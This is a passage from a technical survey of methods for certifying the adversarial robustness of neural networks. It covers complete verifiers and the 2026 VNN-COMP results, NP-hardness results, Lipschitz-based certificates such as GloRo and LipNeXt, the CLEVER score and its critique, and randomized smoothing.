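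Finding a counterexample at any point also ends the search. Once every ReLU on a branch has been split, the subproblem is linear and a linear program can decide it, which makes the method complete. A verifier can also split the input range, as in the example network. That works well with five inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

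In α,β-CROWN, the α stands for the adjustable slopes described earlier and the β for the way the program uses the splits. In the one-input network, splitting a neuron shortens the range of x. In a deep network, the condition "this neuron is active" cuts the perturbation set along an irregular surface, so the verifier cannot just shrink the box. Suppose that L(x) is a linear lower bound on the margin and that the subproblem requires z(x) ≥ 0, where z is also linear. For any β ≥ 0, L(x) − βz(x) is no larger than L(x) wherever the condition holds, so its minimum over the entire set is a valid bound for the subproblem. For example, let L(x) = x on the set from −1 to 1, with the condition x ≥ 0.5. Ignoring the condition gives a bound of −1, while setting β = 1 gives x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, the true minimum. The program tunes both β and the slopes by gradient ascent, and can process many subproblems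 at once on a graphics processor. It also adds constraints that tie several neurons together, which is one of the ways around the convex relaxation barrier, and for smaller networks it can call a mixed-integer solver.

Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN built on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The trees had 163 to 2,535 subproblems, and the bound did not get worse in at least 96.6% of the steps from a problem to one of its subproblems. They therefore split several neurons at once and skipped the subproblems in between, going back only to find where the proof first succeeded. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

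All of these programs return exact answers about the set they are given, but they handle some sets better than others. Linear constraints can describe the l-infinity and l1 balls because these have flat sides, but they can't exactly describe an l2 ball, which is round. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers usually assume l-infinity, and that methods which move from one linear region to the next do better on l2.

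### Why no verifier is fast on every network

The 2026 competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino proposed, encodes random 3-SAT formulas in ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. No known method solves all such formulas quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

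The benchmark's networks have one hidden layer, one input per variable and two outputs. One way to build a network of this size is to let each input run from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and give each clause a neuron. For the clause "A or not B or C", the neuron computes ReLU(B − A − C). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause fails (B true, A and C false) and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output sums this difference over all variables. A verifier that decides whether any input brings the first output to 1 while keeping the second at 0 has also decided whether the formula can be satisfied.

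Katz and colleagues stated that verification is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. A separate result shows that it stays hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks in which every ReLU reads just one input. The hardness depends on the ReLUs, since *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that a network whose activation functions all pass their input on unchanged reduces to a linear program.

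These results concern the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The proof uses only a box of inputs and a threshold on the output, and a robustness question about two classes has that form. Some robust networks therefore have no short proof of their robustness, unless NP = coNP. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the true one.

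The theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and their proofs rely on contrived instances. Even contrived instances can be manageable. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers settled all 100 SAT ReLU networks, which encode formulas of up to 100 variables, in under two minutes per network.

Difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function, as it did for f and g in the previous section. Another competition benchmark, Relusplitter, has 120 instances that mix original networks with versions rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons. Two verifiers settled all 120, but PyRAT, which finished third overall, settled only 94. How hard trained networks are to verify in practice therefore has to be measured.

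### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest such measurement. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits, which usually totalled no more than six hours. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and gave no bonus for speed. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants had voted for, with 3,373 instances in total.

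| Verifier | Score, out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

Vibecheck unexpectedly finished ahead of every other tool except α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the regular track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines known techniques, including adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that its makers describe as "maybe new". So an AI system can now write much of a competitive verifier, although the rankings don't show whether it can come up with better methods.

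The winner settled 94% of the instances, but that figure doesn't measure how many realistic robustness questions a verifier can answer. Nearly a third of the track, 1,080 instances, came from safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. These classifiers also accounted for 662 of the winner's 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows how much the benchmarks differ.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
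|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 |

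Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to difficulty. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input range into small pieces. Proofs about VGG16, a full-sized image classifier from 2014, are an achievement, but the benchmark has just 18 instances, some of which alter a single pixel. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of neurons in the first layers.

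The vision transformers show the opposite. Transformers are the design behind most current language models, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark uses one transformer with two layers and one with three. They classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly and are tested at an l-infinity radius of only 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this and six other benchmarks in the track, had shrunk the networks to make them verifiable. The winner still left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but no other verifier came close to reproducing that result.

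The percentages also depend on how the images were selected. For the transformers, the proposers removed images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a fast bound could already certify. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify and kept some with known adversarial examples. This selection makes the benchmarks better for comparing verifiers, but it also means that a verifier's 80% success rate on them can't be read as the network's certified accuracy.

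### Time-outs on networks trained for proof

Konstantin Kaulen's figures for his certifiably trained networks avoid this problem because he didn't select the images. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Together, those took almost 35 days of running time.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on about 1.3% of images at radius 8/255. At 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. Training for the larger radius probably constrains a network so heavily that the bounds are tight almost everywhere, though it also greatly reduces accuracy.

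At 2/255, too many queries time out to determine which of the two networks is more robust. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and the wider one 60.28%, but if every unfinished query turned out to be robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%. The wider network may well be more robust. It would take more verification time or better bounds to settle the ranking.

Kaulen also drew 60 of these queries for the competition, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38 of the 60, with an average time limit of six minutes. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of little practical use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time. These networks had been trained to make proofs easy. In their survey, Li and colleagues put the practical limit for complete verifiers at around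 100,000 neurons for networks trained that way, and around 10,000 for others.

Some verifiers offer only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolbox whose exact mode can take time exponential in the number of undecided neurons, so it also offers a mode based on sampling. This mode runs the network on points drawn from the perturbation set and derives a range that should contain the output for a new random point with a stated probability. Its running time grows only with the time needed to run the network, so it can handle models far too large for exact analysis. But an attacker does not pick points at random, and a set in which 99.9% of points are safe can still contain an adversarial example.

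## Lipschitz bounds and the CLEVER score

The verifiers in the last two sections trace a perturbation set through the network and must start again for each image. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. Once researchers know this limit for a network, they can certify an image with only one run of the network and one division.

### From the margin to a radius

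Let m(x) be the margin at x between the predicted class and a rival. If L is a Lipschitz constant for m, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld, so

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the distance is less than m(x)/L, so this ratio is the certified radius. With several rival classes, each has its own margin and constant, and the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios. The radius of 0.075 for the two-pixel image came from this formula, with a margin of 0.3 and a constant of 4.

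The smallest valid constant is the maximum size of the margin's gradient, which lists the margin's slope with respect to each pixel. Weng and colleagues give the rule for choosing the gradient's norm: if changes are measured in the lp norm, the gradient must be measured in the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This pairs l-infinity with l1, and l2 with itself. The two-pixel margin, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, has the gradient (2, −1) everywhere, so its constant is 3 for l-infinity changes, √5 for l2 and 2 for l1. Dividing 0.3 by these constants gives 0.1, 0.134 and 0.15, which are exactly the minimum distances from the first section.

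The formula is exact in that case because the margin can fall at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. It is not exact for the one-input network, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0 the output is 0.1 and the slope never exceeds 1, so the certified radius is 0.1. Yet f never drops below 0.1, so no change to x alters the class. The certified radius is too small because f is steep only between 0 and 0.5, where it is rising, while a Lipschitz constant bounds the rate of change in both directions and so allows for a fall that never happens.

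A local constant, which covers only the inputs within some distance R, can give a larger radius than the global constant. At x = −1, f is flat within a distance of 1, so with R = 1 the local constant is 0 and certifies the full distance of 1, while the global constant certifies only 0.1. A local constant can never certify more than R, because it is valid only within that distance.

### Multiplying the layers

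Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. A ReLU never stretches distances, so multiplying the constants of the linear layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Szegedy's group used this product in 2013 to explain why networks are fragile.

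In the one-input network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 0.5), so a change of 1 in x moves the pair by √2 in l2. The second layer subtracts one number from the other, which can multiply a change by up to √2. Multiplying the two factors gives a bound of 2, which reduces the certified radius at x = 0 to 0.05, half of what the true constant gives. The bound is too high because the first layer moves both numbers in the same direction, while the second layer's output changes most when they move in opposite directions.

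This error multiplies with depth. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), cites a calculation that assumes wide layers whose most-stretched directions are random and independent of each other. The product then overestimates the constant by a factor of about π at each junction between layers, or about 30,000 for a ten-layer network. Real layers are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why the product certifies almost nothing for an ordinary deep network. LipSDP gets a tighter bound by solving a large convex optimisation problem, and LipMIP uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region. Both need far more computation, which removes much of the reason for using a Lipschitz constant.

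As with interval bounds, the looseness depends on the weights. The rewritten network g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) computes the same function as f, but its weights are 1, −1 and −1. The product of their absolute values is 1, so the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. Researchers have therefore focused on networks for which the product bound is tight.

### GloRo training and orthogonal layers

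One way to get such a network is to include the bound in training. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson did this in 2021 with GloRo (short for "globally robust"). A GloRo network has one extra output, which stands for "not certified". To score this output, the network adds ε times the Lipschitz constant of the margin to each rival class's score and takes the highest result. In the two-pixel example, with a constant of 4 and ε = 0.05, adding 0.2 to the "dog" score gives 0.9. The "cat" score of 1.0 is still higher, so the answer is certified. With ε = 0.1, adding 0.4 gives 1.1, so the network outputs "not certified".

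Training treats the extra output as one more wrong answer. To reduce the loss, the network has to widen its margins relative to its Lipschitz constant. The check is fast enough to run with every prediction, so a deployed system can decline to answer when the check fails. However, rounding errors in the constant can undermine the proof.

In principle this need not reduce accuracy. Mangal and colleagues describe a theorem by Leino that applies when inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart. It says that some function then classifies every input correctly, and that this function's margin divided by its global constant is the exact distance to the boundary. A function whose margin equals that distance would have this property. However, a piecewise-linear network needs more capacity to approximate such a function than to be robust without being certifiable, and the theorem doesn't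 show that training will find one.

Another approach is to design the network so that its layers have a fixed Lipschitz constant. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, rotates or reflects its input and leaves every l2 length unchanged. Its constant is therefore 1, and because it scales every direction equally, stacking such layers avoids the mismatch that made the product loose. ReLUs don't preserve lengths because they set negative numbers to zero, so designers often use activation functions that do, such as one that sorts the numbers in pairs.

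Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a new constant of 1 but shrinks the margins by the same factor, so a constant of 1 does not by itself make a network robust. Orthogonal layers help because they keep the proven constant close to the true one. If the whole list of scores has a constant of 1, the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the input, so a margin of 0.3 certifies an l2 radius of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21.

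### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this type. Earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, often with slow operations such as matrix inversion. LipNeXt's training method keeps the matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at each step. Computing the rotation exactly requires the exponential of a matrix A, but large networks train in such small steps that the first few terms of the exponential's series, such as I + A + A²/2, are enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

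LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, the small filters that image networks normally use to combine neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all l2 distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its features by one position in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix features. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

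The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, with all radii in l2. A change of size 36/255 could move a single colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a level each. AOL and BRONet are earlier networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. "Extra images" means the training data included images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
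|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

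Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Extra data helped more than model size at these radii. Extra images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, and LipNeXt, with more than seven times as many parameters, scored only 1.3 points above that.

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet is an earlier network from the same research line as GloRo.

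| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

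These proofs cover networks far larger than complete verifiers can handle, and accuracy was still rising at two billion parameters. But the gains are modest for the size. At radius 36/255, the largest network is half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet that was trained with extra images and has about a twenty-third of the parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, but the network is still certified on fewer than a quarter of the photographs.

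The method also requires a purpose-built network. This excludes standard transformers because, as Mangal and colleagues point out, their attention layers have no Lipschitz bound. For the networks most people use, the Lipschitz constant has to come from another method.

### How CLEVER estimates the constant

Weng and colleagues proposed to estimate it by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one image and one rival class, the calculation goes as follows:

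1. Choose a norm and a radius R, and draw 1,024 random points from the ball of that radius around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point, measure its size in the paired norm, and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a probability distribution with a finite upper end to the maxima, and use the upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
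5. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate. The score is the result, or R if that is smaller.

The score for attacks that aim at any wrong class is the lowest score across all rival classes. Weng and colleagues set R to 5 in their experiments.

The fitting step is there because the steepest of a finite number of points is rarely the steepest point in the ball. A theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, states that the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions, if it approaches any. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end, because a Lipschitz function has a limited gradient. In this family, the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y is

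exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a,

and 1 from a upwards. The fit chooses a, b and c to match the 500 maxima, and a is the estimated constant.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover ReLU networks. They are linear within each region, so their gradients take only a finite number of sizes, and the maximum of such a quantity has no limiting distribution of the required kind. The fit can therefore be justified only by experiment. A standard statistical test failed to reject it for at least 93% of the images on every network that Weng and colleagues tried. This supports the fitted curve within the range of the data, but the estimate depends on the curve's endpoint, which lies beyond that range.

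### An estimate of a lower bound

Sampling tends to underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which makes the score too high. This happens when the samples miss the part of the ball where the function is steepest and the fit does not correct for it. Unlike a certified radius, the score can then exceed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Weng and colleagues' results include such cases. The table compares average scores in l2 with the average distance at which a strong attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, succeeded on the same images. If the scores were true lower bounds, their average could not exceed the average attack distance.

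| Network | Wrong class the attack aimed for | Attack distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| Convolutional with capped ReLUs, MNIST | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Most likely | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In the last row, the score is more than twice the distance of adversarial examples that the attack found. Individual scores can also be wrong where the averages show no error. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. For the other two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. These percentages include only the errors that this attack exposed, so the true rates could be higher. In l-infinity, the score never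 exceeded the attack distance on the three ImageNet networks, but it was five or six times smaller than the best attack distance for random targets, which left much more room for error.

In *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested how well the CLEVER score predicts which images an attack can cause a network to misclassify. Computing the score for 1,000 ImageNet images took between 196 and 331 seconds per image. The score distributions for images on which the attack succeeded and those on which it failed overlapped by 7.5% to 19%, compared with 0.9% to 11% for the researchers' own measure, ACTS. ACTS is also much faster to compute, but it uses the directions that the attack explores, which favours it in this comparison and makes it dependent on the attack.

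### Goodfellow's counterexample and the reply

The most direct criticism came within months of CLEVER's publication. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that gradient masking, in which gradients are misleading, can inflate the score just as it inflates accuracy under attack. Its example rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the network. This hardly changes ordinary images and leaves the network as easy to fool as before, but the rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point.

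In a one-pixel example, the classifier's margin is x and the input is x = 0.1. The boundary is 0.1 away and the slope is 1 everywhere, so CLEVER correctly gives 0.1. Adding rounding barely moves the boundary but makes every sampled slope zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, and the score rises to its cap of 5, about 50 times the true distance.

A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a very large Lipschitz constant. CLEVER can detect this constant only if a sample lands on a ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step in the one-pixel case, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them. An image has more pixels that could land on a ramp, but the ramps can be made narrow enough to keep that unlikely.

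Goodfellow also argued that the problem can arise by accident, because rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero where the output of part of the network has levelled off. The program gives no warning, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. He pointed out that CLEVER estimates a bound but doesn't guarantee it.

Most of the original team replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses the network's raw scores rather than its final probabilities, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and its many random samples should escape small regions of masking. To handle a rounding step, they borrow a technique from attacks and run the network with the rounding but compute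 the gradient as if the rounding were not there. In the one-pixel example, this restores a slope of 1 and a score of about 0.1.

They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images. The average l2 score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 when the network first reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG. The defences therefore no longer inflated the score.

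The reply also contains a version of the score that accounts for curvature. If b is the size of the gradient at the image and a is the greatest curvature in the ball, the margin falls by at most br + ar²/2 at distance r, and the radius is the r at which this bound equals the margin at the image. The inequality is a theorem for smooth networks, but the program again estimates a by sampling, so the radius is also an estimate.

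*On Extensions of CLEVER* handles masking that the user knows about and can remove by hand, which Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't offer a way to detect unnoticed masking or turn the estimate into a bound, although it concludes that it has remedied Goodfellow's concerns. Luo and colleagues' survey also finds that methods like CLEVER provide no formal certificates, though they scale well and often give tight estimates.

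### Attacks, samples and norms

Certificates from LipNeXt and GloRo networks are attack-independent, as all certificates are. CLEVER is attack-independent only in that computing it doesn't require running an attack. An attack can still refute a CLEVER score, as the Inception-v3 results show, and the score depends on which points the program samples and whether their gradients are informative.

Both numbers depend on the norm. An orthogonal matrix has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in l2 but can have a larger one in l-infinity. For example, rotating the change (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which has the same l2 length but is 41% larger in l-infinity. LipNeXt's certificates are therefore l2 certificates.

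CLEVER accepts any lp norm from l1 to l-infinity, but the user has to pick one before sampling, and the choice can change which network looks better. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues' network with one hidden layer scored 0.819 in l2, ahead of a convolutional network with 0.721. In l-infinity, the convolutional network scored higher, with 0.057 against 0.041. The strongest attack in each norm needed larger changes to fool the convolutional network, so the reversal may come from errors in the estimates rather than from the networks.

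## Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at an l2 radius of 1, using a standard network. Seven years later, Hu and colleagues certified at most 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at that radius. The smoothing guarantee is weaker, because it holds with high probability rather than certainty. But the method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any design and size.

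### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing builds a new classifier g from a base classifier f, which can be any network. To classify an image, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent for each number in the image. Formally, g(x) is the class c that maximizes the probability that f(x + noise) = c.

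The noise is far larger than the changes the method protects against. ImageNet classifiers usually receive an image as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194. The certified radii are mostly between 0.5 and 3. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out an attacker's much smaller change.

In the two-pixel example, the margin of "cat" over "dog" is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, which equals 0.3 at the image. Noise with σ = 0.1 shifts this margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √5, or 0.224. The margin is 1.34 standard deviations above zero, so "cat" scores higher on 91% of the noisy copies.

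### From a majority to a radius

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of such numbers are below 2.33. Suppose that f answers A on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. The proof shows how far an attacker can move x before A could lose its majority:

1. Fix a change δ with l2 length d. It moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so that the cloud is centred on x + δ instead of x.
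2. Many classifiers answer A on a share p of the first cloud. Look for the one that answers A least often on the second.
3. Each noisy image is more likely in one cloud than in the other, and the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far the image lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier answers A where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test between two hypotheses, implies that no other classifier does worse.
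4. This worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It answers A on a share p of the first cloud, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
5. Moving the centre by d towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − d. While this is positive, more than half of the second cloud is still on A's side.

The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For a change of length 1, even the worst-case classifier returns A on 63% of the noisy copies.

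Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because f could be the worst-case classifier in the proof. This holds in every direction, so the certified set is exactly an l2 ball. The two-pixel classifier has a flat boundary, so the formula gives the exact minimum distance to it, 0.1 × 1.34 = 0.134. A deep network's boundary is curved, so its smoothed version may be robust beyond the certified radius.

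With more than two classes, an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this radius is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula. Most implementations still use the simpler formula, which amounts to assuming that all the remaining votes go to a single rival class.

A later proof connects smoothing with Lipschitz bounds. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses the fact that σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), where p(x) is the probability of class A at x, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in l2 for every base classifier. This quantity reaches zero when p(x) falls to one half, so dividing it by the Lipschitz constant gives the same radius. An ordinary deep network has no useful Lipschitz bound, but averaging its output over noise creates a function that has one.

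### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on its true probability, using a procedure whose result is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

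The second step needs fresh copies because the winner of the first count may have won by chance. If 99% of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is slightly below 0.99, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.145 instead of the 1.163 that 0.99 would give.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the procedure can prove only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, that is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5. The next table shows how slowly this limit rises as n grows.

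| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Doubling σ doubles every radius in the table, but f then has to classify noisier images. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. The copies are independent, so several processors can share the work.

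### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. Even if f answers A on 99% of the noisy copies of x, it can give a different answer on an image very close to x, and an attacker could use that image against f. An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy g, which takes a vote over f's answers on noisy copies.

Prediction can use far fewer noisy copies of an image than certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and was right on 65% of images at σ = 0.25. It abstained when the vote was too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can't change g's answer within the certified radius, but a perturbation just inside it may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

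Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 500 certificates each failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 39%. Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses for this reason. They add that a lower error rate requires many more copies, but this seems overstated. When all the copies agree, reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error rate.

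A smoothing certificate, like any other, doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image can receive one even if an attacker altered it before it reached the classifier. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 on every input. Smoothing would certify its answer on every input at a radius of 0.67σ, even though the classifier can't tell any two images apart.

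### Removing the noise first

Networks trained on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing proof assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the denoiser and the ordinary classifier together can serve as f, and the certificate stays valid however badly the denoiser works.

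Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by recovering training images from mixtures of the form

√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise.

Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the method first finds the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ². On the model's pixel scale, σ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.8. The method then multiplies the noisy image by √α, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier. Image generators normally repeat the denoising step hundreds of times, but repeating it here made the classifier less accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because each repetition adds a little noise, which can only destroy information about the original image.

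Neither network needed further training, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%. Two teams improved on parts of this in 2025:

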